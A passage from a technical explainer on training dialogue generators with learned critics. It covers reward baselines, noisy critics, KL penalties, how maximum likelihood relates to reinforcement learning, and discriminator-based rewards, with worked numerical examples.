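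Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes how noisy the updates are. If the critic accepts 90% of the responses to some context, and rewards are ±1 with no baseline, nine updates in ten reinforce whatever the generator wrote. The average reward is 0.8, and subtracting it gives accepted responses +0.2 and rejected ones −1.8. The average squared reward falls from 1 to 0.36, and each rejected response counts for more than each accepted one.

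Lu and colleagues don't mention a baseline beyond the one implicit in ±1. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common choice today, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward as the baseline, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. With the division, multiplying all the rewards by 10 makes practically no difference. If every response in the group gets the same verdict, the baseline cancels the reward and the group contributes no update.

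In CORAL, Santra and colleagues use the critic's score minus a fixed margin m as the reward, without applying a cut-off. The table compares the codings for three of the invented responses from the previous section. The ±1 and 0/1 columns use the ideal scores for one negative per true pair, and the CORAL columns use the ideal scores for four negatives per true pair.

| Response | ±1 | 0/1 | CORAL, m = 0 | CORAL, m = 0.4 |
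|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | +1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Bland | +1 or −1 | 1 or 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Ill-fitting | −1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.39 |

A soft score keeps information that the cut-off discards. A tiny error in the critic can change the bland response's ±1 reward by 2 but barely changes its CORAL reward. However, a soft score also rewards a response for scoring 0.95 instead of 0.90, a difference that may mean nothing.

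Santra and colleagues chose the margin by average critic score on validation data. For generators trained from scratch, they chose 0 on everyday conversations and 0.4 on Ubuntu technical support. For generators that started from Blenderbot, a pretrained chatbot, they chose 0.2.

The margin, which the CORAL paper calls a baseline, changes what the generator learns as well as reducing noise. The proof above requires samples from the generator, but in the best from-scratch setting CORAL used the human response with probability 0.8, and the average of ∇log P over human responses is generally not zero. With m = 0.4, a human response that scores 0.20 gets a negative reward, so training makes it less likely. With m = 0 and only human responses, CORAL becomes maximum likelihood with each example weighted by its score.

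### A critic that is wrong a quarter of the time

Suppose that Lu and colleagues' critic is right 75% of the time on generated responses, as it is on human-written ones, and that its errors are independent coin flips. The average rewards are then:

- relevant response: 0.75 × (+1) + 0.25 × (−1) = +0.5
- irrelevant response: 0.25 × (+1) + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5

The expected update still points in the right direction, at half the strength. El Mansouri and colleagues give the general rule. If the critic wrongly accepts a share ρ₊ of bad responses and wrongly rejects a share ρ₋ of good ones, the gap between the average rewards for good and bad responses is multiplied by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. Only this gap affects the expected update, because a baseline can cancel any constant added to all rewards.

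Each individual reward is still +1 or −1, so a single update is as noisy as before. Matching the reliability of a perfect critic therefore takes four times as many samples. With the 60% accuracy that Lu and colleagues got from partner personas, the factor is 0.2 and it takes 25 times as many samples.

Large language models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the share was 30%, although the simple theory predicts that independent errors only slow learning.

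A frozen critic gives the same verdict every time it sees the same persona and response, so sampling that pair again doesn't correct an error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors random if, for a given correct verdict, they don't depend on the query or the response, and systematic if they do. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to an exact checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning. A rule that accepted any answer containing the word "python" made performance collapse, even though few answers contained it at first.

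Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format also caused only a delay, because the models switched to another format. In dialogue, though, if the critic tends to reject questions such as "How long have you been serving?", the generator could learn to avoid them and still earn high rewards, while users would lose a whole class of good replies.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the kind of error a critic makes matters more than how often it makes one, and its error rate changes with the generator's output, so the 75% figure can't show which errors the generator will learn to trigger.

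### Why one accepted response is enough

Even a perfect critic leaves a lot undecided. If Z is the total probability of the accepted responses, the average ±1 reward is

J = Z − (1 − Z) = 2Z − 1.

This is highest when Z = 1, no matter how the generator divides the probability among the accepted responses. If the critic accepts "I love Metallica too", "Have you seen them live?" and "I'm more of a jazz person", a generator scores 1 whether it uses all three equally or always says the first. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves this for 0/1 rewards, where the maximum is also 1.

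Training tends to favour responses that are already common, because the generator samples them more often, so they are reinforced more often. Lochab and colleagues derive this for a simplified model in which all accepted responses get the same positive reward. If one accepted response has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.1, the logarithm of their ratio grows on average in proportion to the difference, 0.2. This widens the gap, so the next update widens it faster. A response with a probability of 0.001 has less than a 1% chance of appearing among eight samples, so it will seldom get any reward. Even if the responses start with equal probabilities, chance differences between samples are enough to start the process.

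A soft score doesn't solve the problem. Dymetman (*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) points out that if one output earns a higher reward than all others, the best policy always produces that output. Under CORAL's reward, that would be the response the critic scores highest.

### The KL penalty

The standard remedy is to charge the generator for moving away from its starting model. Let P₀ be the starting model, usually the generator after maximum likelihood training. The KL divergence is the average of log[P(r | c)/P₀(r | c)] over the generator's samples, and training maximises

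average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In effect, each response now earns an adjusted reward:

R(r) − β log[P(r | c)/P₀(r | c)]

The more a response has gained in probability, the less it earns. At the optimum, the adjusted reward must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from a lower-earning response to a higher-earning one would improve the result. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for P gives

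P(r | c) ∝ P₀(r | c) × exp(R(r)/β).

With ±1 rewards, this multiplies the probability of every accepted response by e^(1/β) and of every rejected one by e^(−1/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds of acceptance therefore rise by a factor of e^(2/β).

Suppose the critic accepts 40% of the starting model's responses and β = 1. The odds of acceptance are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Multiplying them by e² (7.39) gives 4.93, or an acceptance rate of about 83%. This is the optimum because accepted and rejected responses now have the same adjusted reward. Accepted responses are 2.08 times as probable as before, so their adjusted reward is 1 − log 2.08 = 0.27. Rejected responses are 0.28 times as probable as before, so theirs is −1 − log 0.28 = 0.27.

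The probabilities of all accepted responses grow by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. If three accepted responses started at 20%, 15% and 5%, they end at about 42%, 31% and 10%.

The table shows other values of β for the same starting model. In the last column, the critic is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. This halves the reward gap, so the factor becomes e^(1/β).

| β | Increase in odds, perfect critic | Relevant responses, perfect critic | Relevant responses, 75% accurate critic |
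|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 times | 64% | 52% |
| 1 | 7.4 times | 83% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 55 times | 97% | 83% |

Without a penalty, independent errors mainly slow training. With a penalty, they also lower the generator's final performance, because the reward signal shrinks while the penalty stays at full strength. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO. They also correct the rewards using estimates of the two error rates, which improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. In the simple case here, halving the penalty weight β has the same effect on the optimum as correcting the rewards.

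The penalty also makes the reward's scale matter. Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 10, and switching the rewards from ±1 to 0/1 at β = 1 lowers the acceptance rate from 83% to 64%. A baseline still doesn't change the optimum, because it cancels in the rescaling.

The same β can lead to very different acceptance rates, depending on the starting model. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target rate and calculating β from it. With ±1 rewards, reaching 90% requires a β of about 0.46 if the starting rate is 10%, and 0.91 if it is 50%. Acceptance rates also vary between contexts under the same β. At β = 1, a context where the critic initially accepts 10% of responses ends at only 45%, while one that starts at 90% ends at nearly 99%.

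The fixed proportions also help with a relevance critic, which may accept a jumble of relevant words. The starting model gives such a jumble a tiny probability, and the formula limits how much this can grow. With a starting acceptance rate of 40%, no response can become more than 2.5 times as probable, even as β approaches zero. Lochab and colleagues prefer to equalise the probabilities of correct solutions, and their method improved success over 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points on a mathematics competition. But equalising the probabilities of all the texts that a relevance critic accepts would also make the jumbled ones more probable.

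### How far real training follows the formula

The formula assumes that the generator can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. Dymetman tests what happens when the model is too limited. A small model generates sequences of three digits from 0 to 2, and the checker accepts the nine sequences whose first and last digits match. The trained model can use only the middle digit when choosing the last, so it can reliably match the first digit only by leaving out some of the nine accepted sequences.

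With a weak penalty (equivalent to β = 0.2 for ±1 rewards), the trained model wrote 0, 0, 0 97% of the time, whereas the formula would have kept all nine accepted sequences in their original proportions. A modern dialogue generator can use all the earlier tokens, so it doesn't have this particular limitation. Still, preserving thousands of relevant replies in the right proportions is harder than memorising one. Dymetman presents the resulting loss of variety as a likely tendency, not as something proven for all models.

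The form of the penalty also matters. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares a penalty on the full distribution with one that depends only on the total shares of good and bad responses. The second doesn't affect the proportions within either group, so it can't restore a good response that training has made less likely.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested full penalties with β up to 0.3 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, a β of 0.3 kept the diversity score at 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and the model found a correct solution within eight attempts 83% of the time. On a mathematical task, the same β reduced success within eight attempts to 21%, while a method that replayed earlier correct solutions reached 82%. How much the penalty reduces accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task, and these results don't include dialogue.

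Lu and colleagues mention no KL penalty. Their low learning rate and early stopping probably keep the generators fairly close to the starting models, but neither guarantees that the accepted responses keep their proportions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), most papers on language models include such a penalty. If the starting model stays fixed, the accumulated penalty can eventually outweigh the reward and stall training. A method called ProRL periodically replaces P₀ with a recent version of the generator. By the formula above, each replacement lets the odds rise by another factor of e^(2/β) if training reaches the optimum each time, so the penalty then limits the speed of change more than its total size.

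## Why can the critic credit a response that differs from the reference?

A relevance critic can credit a response that differs from the reference because the reference isn't one of its inputs. During reinforcement learning, the critic in the partner-persona system reads only the generated persona and the generated response, and a positive verdict rewards a relevant response whether or not it resembles the reference. In the 2021 version of their paper, Lu and colleagues say a main reason for using a critic is to reward high-quality responses that differ from the reference. Maximum likelihood "might fail to capture this reward" because such responses are still some distance from the reference.

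Lu and colleagues call the critic's negative verdict the trivial case, since it seems reasonable to penalise an output far from the reference. But the critic can't measure that distance, so it may also reject responses close to the reference. If its 25% error rate is the same for matching and mismatched pairs, it rejects a quarter of human responses paired with their own speaker's persona.

In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a user writes, "Hi, want to go shopping with me?" The first generator guesses that the user loves to shop and drives a BMW, although the user's real profile doesn't mention the car. The second generator replies, "Sure! I love shopping. I am a bit envious." The remark about envy might confuse a user who never mentioned a car. Lu and colleagues picked this example by hand and don't report how the critic classified it.

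In the 2022 version, Lu and colleagues drop the argument and instead give the two motives described in the previous section, more helpful personas and practice with noisy ones. They also remove the word "diverse" from the title, and the critic's stated purpose changes from diversifying responses in the 2021 version to improving them. The update rule is the same in both versions, so if the argument is sound, it applies to both systems.

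### Three possible replies

In the PersonaChat dialogue about *Game of Thrones*, the worker whose persona mentions skiing replied, "No, I do not have much time for TV." Suppose a generator chooses between this reference, "I'd rather be out skiing" and "I don't know", and the critic accepts the first two and rejects the third. A real critic might accept or reject such a bland reply, whose ideal score is near 0.5.

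If the generator gives a reply probability P and the critic gives it reward R, the expected policy gradient on that reply's logit is P × (R − J), where J is the average reward. Here J is −0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2. The maximum likelihood gradient is 1 − P for the reference and −P for every other reply.

| Reply | Probability | Verdict | Policy gradient | Maximum likelihood, one reference | Maximum likelihood, both replies in the data |
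|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.6 | −1 | −0.48 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| "I'd rather be out skiing" | 0.3 | +1 | +0.36 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| "No, I do not have much time for TV" | 0.1 | +1 | +0.12 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

The critic raises the logit of the skiing reply, while maximum likelihood on the single reference lowers it. Maximum likelihood lowers the bland reply's logit twice as much as the skiing reply's, but only because the bland reply was twice as probable. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) write in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* that all alternatives are "equally penalized through normalization", whether near the reference or far from it.

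One small maximum likelihood step (η = 0.1) lowers the skiing reply's logit but raises its probability from 0.300 to 0.302, because the bland reply's logit falls further. If training keeps repeating this one example, though, the reference's probability approaches 1 and the skiing reply's approaches 0.

The table also shows a weakness of the critic. Although the critic accepts the reference, the reference gets the smallest boost, +0.12, because the generator seldom writes it. Maximum likelihood works better in this case, since it gives the largest boost to references that the generator is unlikely to write.

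### When the data contain both replies

The last column of the table assumes that the dataset contains this context many times, with the skiing reply as the reference half the time. The average maximum likelihood gradient is then positive for both good replies. More generally, the average loss is lowest when the generator produces each response as often as people do. With unlimited data and a flexible enough generator, the skiing reply would therefore end up with the right probability.

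So the 2021 argument holds for single examples and scarce data, but not for the maximum likelihood objective in the limit of infinite data. Dialogue data are scarce in this sense because the same combination of persona and several turns of conversation hardly ever occurs twice. The generator has to learn about the skiing reply from other contexts in which people with similar personas talked about their hobbies. It does so because all contexts share the same parameters, and it also starts from a model pretrained on far more text. Lu and colleagues make only two passes through the data, which further limits how much the generator can memorise the references.

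Another remedy is to collect more references for each context, as in DailyDialog++. Maximum likelihood could then credit several replies without a critic, but people would have to write the additional references.

Even with unlimited data, the two methods would differ. If half of all people answered "I don't know", maximum likelihood would train the generator to give that answer half the time, whereas the critic in the example would still penalise it. In that case the critic helps by removing a common response, which is a different benefit from crediting a rare one.

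### Credit is not variety

A critic that accepts many responses does not necessarily produce a varied generator. The table below shows the same three replies through to the end of training, assuming small steps along the average gradient. It includes a version with the KL penalty from the previous section.

| Training | "I don't know" | Skiing reply | TV reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
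| Maximum likelihood, TV reply only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximum likelihood, both equally often | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Critic, no KL penalty, when the bland reply reaches 1% | 1% | 95% | 4% |
| Critic, KL penalty with β = 1 | 17% | 62% | 21% |

Without a KL penalty, training with the critic mostly replaces one dominant reply with another, because it widens the gap between the more common good reply and the less common one. Maximum likelihood on both references narrows that gap. The KL penalty keeps the two good replies in their original 3:1 ratio.

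The two methods also behave differently when the generator can't match its target exactly. This difference comes from the direction of the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. Maximum likelihood minimises the divergence from the data to the generator:

KL(data ‖ P) = Σ data(r) × log[data(r)/P(r)]

This sum becomes very large if people often give a response to which P assigns almost no probability, so the generator has to cover everything that people say. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a target too, which is the optimal distribution P* derived in the previous section, proportional to P₀ × exp(R/β). The penalised objective equals a constant minus β × KL(P ‖ P*), where

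KL(P ‖ P*) = Σ P(r) × log[P(r)/P*(r)].

The generator's own probability now weights each term. Leaving out a good response therefore brings a small penalty, while putting probability on a response that is very unlikely under P* brings a large one. Norouzi and colleagues showed this contrast for reference-based rewards, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for learned reward models.

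Suppose the target probability is 49.5% for each of two good replies and 1% for an irrelevant one. Suppose also that a limited generator can only spread its probability evenly or concentrate it on the skiing reply.

| | Target | Broad generator | Narrow generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing reply | 49.5% | 33.3% | 98% |
| TV reply | 49.5% | 33.3% | 1% |
| Irrelevant reply | 1% | 33.3% | 1% |
| KL(target ‖ generator) | | 0.36 | 1.59 |
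| KL(generator ‖ target) | | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Maximum likelihood would produce the broad generator, a third of whose replies are irrelevant, while reinforcement learning would produce the narrow one, which almost never gives an irrelevant reply but also almost never gives one of the good ones. A generator that could match the target exactly would bring both divergences to zero, so the direction of the divergence matters less for larger models. The direction still weakens the case for describing a critic as a way to increase diversity.

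### Maximum likelihood as a very strict reward

The policy gradient and maximum likelihood columns in the first table look like the results of different algorithms, but the same formula produces both. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the maximum likelihood gradient as an average over the generator's own samples. If r* is the reference, and 1[r = r*] is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, then

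∇log P(r* | c) = Σ P(r | c) × (1[r = r*] / P(r | c)) × ∇log P(r | c).

The fraction in the middle acts as the reward. In the example, it is 1/0.1 = 10 for the TV reply, which is the reference, and 0 for the other two. The average reward is 1, and subtracting it leaves −1 for the bland reply, −1 for the skiing reply and +9 for the reference. Multiplying by the probabilities gives −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9, the values in the maximum likelihood column. Subtracting the average from the critic's rewards leaves −0.8 for the bland reply and +1.2 for each of the other two. The two methods therefore treat the skiing reply differently only because their rewards differ.

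Gan, Pan and colleagues (*GFT*, 2026) use the same equation to identify two problems with training on examples: only one path earns any reward, and 1/P becomes enormous for unlikely references, which they call gradient explosion. The second problem is less severe than it looks in the equation, because the generator would sample such a reference with probability P, which cancels the 1/P. In ordinary maximum likelihood training, the gradient on a token's logit at each position never exceeds 1 in size. Unlikely tokens still get the largest updates, though, and Gan and colleagues report much less stable training when they don't limit these updates.

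As a remedy, Wu and colleagues multiply each token's loss by the probability that the model gives that token. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% with this weighting. But the reward still requires an exact match, so the skiing reply would receive no reward. In dialogue, the weighting could also favour dull replies. If it applied to whole responses, a reference of "I don't know" with a probability of 0.6 would count six times as much as one with a probability of 0.1.

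### Rewards between an exact match and relevance

Other rewards fall between these two and give partial credit. Norouzi and colleagues keep maximum likelihood but replace the reference with a randomly altered version of it. They draw a text r with probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), where the reward falls with each word or character that must change to turn r into the reference, and τ controls how far the texts stray from the reference. This improved speech recognition and machine translation, and at the best settings, training rarely used the unaltered reference.

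In Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, such methods become settings of a single procedure. Each round builds a target distribution

q(r) ∝ exp[(a × log P(r) + R(r)) / (a + b)]

and then trains the generator by maximum likelihood on samples from q. The number a sets how much the generator's current probabilities count, and b pushes q towards giving every response the same probability. If R is 1 for the reference and −∞ for everything else, q contains only the reference and the procedure is ordinary maximum likelihood. With a = 1 and b = 0, q is proportional to P(r) × exp(R(r)), which has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty. With the critic's verdicts as R, the first round's target for the three replies is again 17%, 62% and 21%.

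With the strictest reward, sampling from q means picking an example from the dataset, which takes little computation and always gives a fluent human response. A wider reward lets training explore beyond the dataset, but most of what the generator tries may be poor. Tan and colleagues therefore start with the strict reward and widen it gradually.

For dialogue, it matters which kind of difference the reward tolerates:

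- Edit distance tolerates small changes in wording. It would give "No, I don't have much time for TV" nearly full credit and the skiing reply almost none.
- Similarity in meaning tolerates paraphrase. Sodhi and colleagues give a reward of 1 if a response scores at least 0.6 on BERTScore, a learned measure of similarity to the reference. "I'm too busy for television" could pass, but the skiing reply probably wouldn't, because it says something else.
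- A relevance critic tolerates a different meaning, as long as the response fits the text that the critic reads.

Sodhi and colleagues chose their reward for systems that suggest replies to customer service agents. Staying close to the reference makes sense in that setting, because a fluent reply that confirms the wrong flight would be worse than a clumsy one that confirms the right one. This reasoning doesn't apply to chit-chat, where a reply can differ from the reference and still be appropriate.

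Santra and colleagues combine the reference and the critic in CORAL, which reduces to weighted maximum likelihood if the margin is 0 and it trains only on reference responses. A reference that the critic scores at 0.83 then gets about four times the weight of one that scores 0.20. This weighting can reduce the influence of bland or badly fitting references, but every update still raises the reference's probability relative to other responses. A response that differs from the reference therefore gets no credit, even though a relevance critic supplies the weights.

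CORAL credits responses other than the reference only when it also trains on them. Santra and colleagues tried the generator's own samples, which worked better, and random human utterances from the rest of the training data. Random utterances are always fluent, and the critic can reward the rare one that fits the context. But with a margin of 0, even an utterance that scores 0.01 gets a small positive reward.

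Santra and colleagues also criticise cross-entropy for ignoring the context. This overstates the problem, since the loss contains P(r | c), which depends on the context. However, cross-entropy does not assess how well the reference suits the context, so a perfunctory reference such as "Yes" counts as much as a thoughtful one.

### Maximising the likelihood of acceptance

*Maximum likelihood* usually refers to the probability of the reference, but it can also refer to the probability of a positive verdict. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach for tasks with a yes-or-no checker. If Z is the total probability of the accepted responses, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises Z, while the new method maximises log Z. Their gradients differ by a factor:

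∇log Z = ∇Z / Z

If the critic accepted only the reference, Z would be the reference's probability and log Z would be the usual log-likelihood. If it accepts more responses, log Z is still a log-likelihood, but of producing any one of the accepted responses. A relevance critic therefore changes which responses count as successes, and this matters more than whether the training is called "maximum likelihood" or "reinforcement learning".

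In the example, Z is 0.4. The gradient of log Z is −0.6 for the bland reply, +0.45 for the skiing reply and +0.15 for the TV reply, which is 1.25 times the policy gradient in the first table. Within one context, only the step size changes, and the skiing reply still gains the most. The factor 1/Z gives more weight to contexts where the generator rarely succeeds. A context with 1% acceptance gets a weight of 100, compared with 2.5 for one with 40%.

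The gradient of log Z is also the average of ∇log P over accepted samples, so a developer can draw several responses, discard the rejected ones and average ∇log P over the rest. Sodhi and colleagues' simplest method is close to this. They sample responses from a generator trained by maximum likelihood, keep those with a reward of 1 and fine-tune the generator on them, again by maximum likelihood. As they point out, the generator then learns nothing from the rejected responses.

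*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports up to 20 times better efficiency than GRPO on mathematical reasoning with a perfect checker, when a model makes many attempts at each problem. The extra weight on hard cases is riskier with a relevance critic. If the critic accepts 1% of the responses in some context, many of those acceptances may be mistakes, and the factor of 100 would amplify them.

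Gan and colleagues combine the two kinds of training more directly. For each mathematics problem, they group eight solutions: one from the dataset, three from a stronger model and four from the model in training. They score all eight, normalise the scores as in GRPO and update the model on the whole group. The table compares this with the separate methods on one mathematics benchmark, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

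| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 60.7% |
| GRPO | 66.0% |
| Mixed groups, without the stronger model's solutions | 68.1% |
| Mixed groups | 70.5% |

Fine-tuning used 100,000 examples, while GRPO and the mixed groups used 10,000 problems with eight solutions each. The ranking varied across models and tests. In dialogue, a mixed group would guarantee that training sometimes credits a good response that the generator wouldn't have written. But, as in GRPO, a group would have no effect if the critic accepted every response in it, so even the reference would get no credit.

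### What can a critic add to the same data?

Lu and colleagues train their critic on the same PersonaChat instances as their generators, so everything the critic learned from PersonaChat about skiers and television was available to the generators too. Swamy and colleagues ask more generally why learning a reward model first would help, since it can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data, and sampling from the generator adds none. They prove that if the reward model and the generator can represent the same functions, and training finds the exact optimum, learning a reward first produces the same generator as maximum likelihood on the preferences.

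Sampling doesn't change this unless the reward differs between samples. Swamy and colleagues also consider a method that treats the reference as the preferred response and the generator's sample as the rejected one. In the simplest form of this method, the average update is identical to that of maximum likelihood, because equal penalties on every sample cancel out.

In practice, however, training a reward model first helped. Swamy and colleagues trained models to write summaries, using human comparisons of two summaries. Some models learned directly from the comparisons. For the others, a reward model learned from the same comparisons and ranked 25 new summaries per text, and the generator then trained on the best and worst of these with the same loss as the first group. The second approach won by about 10 to 12 percentage points in comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed roughly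 constant as the amount of data varied.

One explanation is that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple rule for checking takes fewer examples to learn, and reinforcement learning then limits the search to generators that score well under it. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the generator was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model the same size as the generator.

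Swamy and colleagues also tested tasks where checking an output shouldn't be easier than generating it. The advantage shrank to about one percentage point with two-word summaries, and it disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L overlap with a human summary. A reward model can predict that overlap only if it encodes the human summary, and a model that encodes the summary could generate it directly.

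The ROUGE-L result fits the case for relevance critics well. A reward tied to one recorded response can't credit a different one, and it is as hard to learn as the response itself. Judging whether a response suits a skier doesn't require knowing what one particular skier said, so a small classifier may learn to do it from fewer examples than a generator needs. If so, the critic makes better use of limited data without adding information, and Swamy and colleagues predict this advantage would disappear with unlimited data.

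They didn't test relevance critics, though, and they trained their reward models on human comparisons, whereas a relevance critic learns from shuffled pairs. A check can also be simple because it omits something, as Lu and colleagues' critic omits the conversation.

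## How does it differ from a critic trained to pick out the human response?

A critic trained to pick out the human response learns from both human and machine-written responses, so its score reflects how human a response seems. This overlaps with relevance because people mostly give relevant replies. But the critic can still score a fluent reply to the wrong question highly and a relevant but clumsy reply poorly.

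### A discriminator trained alongside the generator

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) is inspired by the Turing test. Its critic, usually called a discriminator, is a binary classifier that reads the two preceding turns and a response, then outputs the probability D that a person wrote the response. It is trained on human responses from the dataset as positive examples and the generator's own responses to the same contexts as negative ones. The generator's reward is D minus a baseline from a value network (a "critic" in the actor-critic sense).

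Before reinforcement learning, the generator trains by maximum likelihood on film subtitles, and the discriminator trains on the generator's output. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. Update the discriminator five times on human responses and newly generated ones.
2. Sample a response from the generator, score it with the discriminator and apply a policy gradient update.
3. Update the generator by maximum likelihood on the human response to the same context.

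When Li and colleagues left out the third step, perplexity rose sharply after a few hours of training. They explain that if the generator gets worse by accident, the discriminator soon recognises everything it writes as machine-generated. All its samples then get low rewards, which show that the responses are bad but not how to write a good one. The human response supplies that information, so this method adds a critic to maximum likelihood without replacing it.

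They also tried REGS (reward for every generation step), which scores each partial response instead of giving every token the same reward. Suppose the user asks for a name, the human response is "I am John" and the generator writes "I don't know". The word "I" is fine in both, but a low reward for the whole response penalises it too. In one version of REGS, the generator completes each partial response five times and the average D of the completions becomes the reward, so a 20-token response needs 100 completions. Another version needs less computation because it trains the discriminator on partial responses directly, but this makes the discriminator less accurate.

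### What an ideal discriminator learns

The derivation for the relevance critic works here too, with different negatives. Let h(r|c) be how often people give response r in context c, and P(r|c) how often the generator does. If training uses equal numbers of human and generated responses, the ideal score is again the share of positives among the examples with this context and response:

D = h(r|c) / [h(r|c) + P(r|c)]

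log[D/(1 − D)] = log[h(r|c)/P(r|c)]

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a recent version of this critic. The denominator inside the logarithm is the generator's own probability of the response, whereas for a relevance critic it is p(r), the response's overall frequency among people. The score of a fixed response therefore changes whenever the generator does.

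In the *Game of Thrones* example, suppose people give the bland reply 20% of the time and each of the other two 40%. The table gives the ideal D for the generator at the start of training and for the lopsided generator produced by training with a relevance critic and no KL penalty.

| Reply | People | Generator at the start | D | Lopsided generator | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 20% | 60% | 0.25 | 1% | 0.95 |
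| Skiing reply | 40% | 30% | 0.57 | 95% | 0.30 |
| TV reply | 40% | 10% | 0.80 | 4% | 0.91 |

At first, the discriminator and the relevance critic score the same two replies highest. Once the skiing reply dominates, the discriminator's score for it drops to 0.30, while a relevance critic would still accept it every time. An up-to-date discriminator therefore works against the loss of variety that a relevance critic can cause.

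The critic trained to pick out the human response also restores the dull reply, which now scores 0.95 because people say it more often than the generator does. When the generator matches people exactly, every response scores 0.5 and the reward no longer favours any of them. Maximum likelihood would reach the same end point with unlimited data, including the 20% of replies that are dull. A relevance critic with a KL penalty has a different target, in which the replies it rejects are rarer than in the starting model.

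The discriminator has this balancing effect only if it keeps learning. If it were frozen at the start, the TV reply's score would stay at 0.80, the highest of the three, and the best policy would be to give that reply every time. A relevance critic doesn't have this problem, because neither p(r|s) nor p(r) depends on the generator. Freezing it doesn't change the ideal score, though the real critic's errors remain.

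### Choosing among three responses

*Skeleton-to-Response* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses a critic that compares candidates. Its system answers a query by editing an old response. For the query "Do you like banana", it might retrieve "Do you like apple" with the response "Yes, apple is my favorite". One generator blanks out the words that don't suit the new query, leaving a skeleton, and another writes a response from the skeleton and the query. Each word is either blanked out or kept, so gradients can't flow back through that choice. Cai and colleagues therefore train both generators by policy gradient with one shared reward, much as Lu and colleagues later did with personas.

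The critic receives the query q and three responses: the human reference, a machine-written response and a random human response to something else. It turns each text into a vector h and computes a score for each response x, using a learned matrix M:

s(x) = h_x · M h_q

A softmax converts the three scores into shares that sum to one. Training raises the share of the human response, and the reward for the generated response r̂ is the logarithm of its own share:

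R = log[ e^s(r̂) / (e^s(reference) + e^s(r̂) + e^s(random)) ]

Suppose the reference scores 3, the generated response 2 and the random one 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the generated response has a share of 0.26 and a reward of about −1.35. If the reference had scored only 1, the same response would have a share of 0.67 and a reward of about −0.41. If the reference scored 3 but the random response happened to fit and also scored 3, the reward would fall to −1.86.

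So the reward depends on the reference, whereas a relevance critic's output doesn't. The reference sets the standard that the generated response has to meet, but the response doesn't have to resemble it. The score s(r̂) uses only the query and the generated response, so a novel response can score well if it suits the query and looks human. The next table compares two possible generated responses to one query, with the random response at 0.

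| Reference's score | Reward if the generated response scores 2 | Reward if it scores 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.35 | −2.17 | 0.82 |
| 1 | −0.41 | −0.86 | 0.45 |

The better response gets the higher reward in both rows, and the reference changes only the size of the difference. A strong reference therefore makes the generator learn more from this query, without favouring responses that copy the reference.

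All these rewards are negative because a share is always below one. Cai and colleagues give update formulas without a baseline, so each update makes the sampled response less likely, but lowers the probability of good responses less than that of bad ones. The average direction is still correct, for the reason given earlier for baselines, but the updates are noisier than necessary.

The random response also makes this partly a relevance critic. If both alternatives came from an even mixture of the generator's responses and random human ones, the ideal score would be, up to a constant,

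s(r) = log[ h(r|q) / (½P(r|q) + ½p(r)) ].

This is an approximation, because the real critic is given exactly one alternative of each kind. Under this approximation, a response scores badly if the generator overuses it or if people say it in all sorts of contexts.

Lu and colleagues contrast their critic with Cai and colleagues' critic, which they describe as trained "in an adversarial manner" to pick out the ground truth. This fits the training examples, which include machine-written responses, but it can suggest that the critic and the generators learn together. In fact, Cai and colleagues trained the critic beforehand and mention updating it alongside the generators only as an option, in a footnote. Lu and colleagues also point out that their own critic takes the generated persona as input, whereas Cai and colleagues' critic doesn't take the skeleton. However, Cai and colleagues' critic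 does take the query, while Lu and colleagues' critic takes no part of the conversation.

The table compares the three critics.

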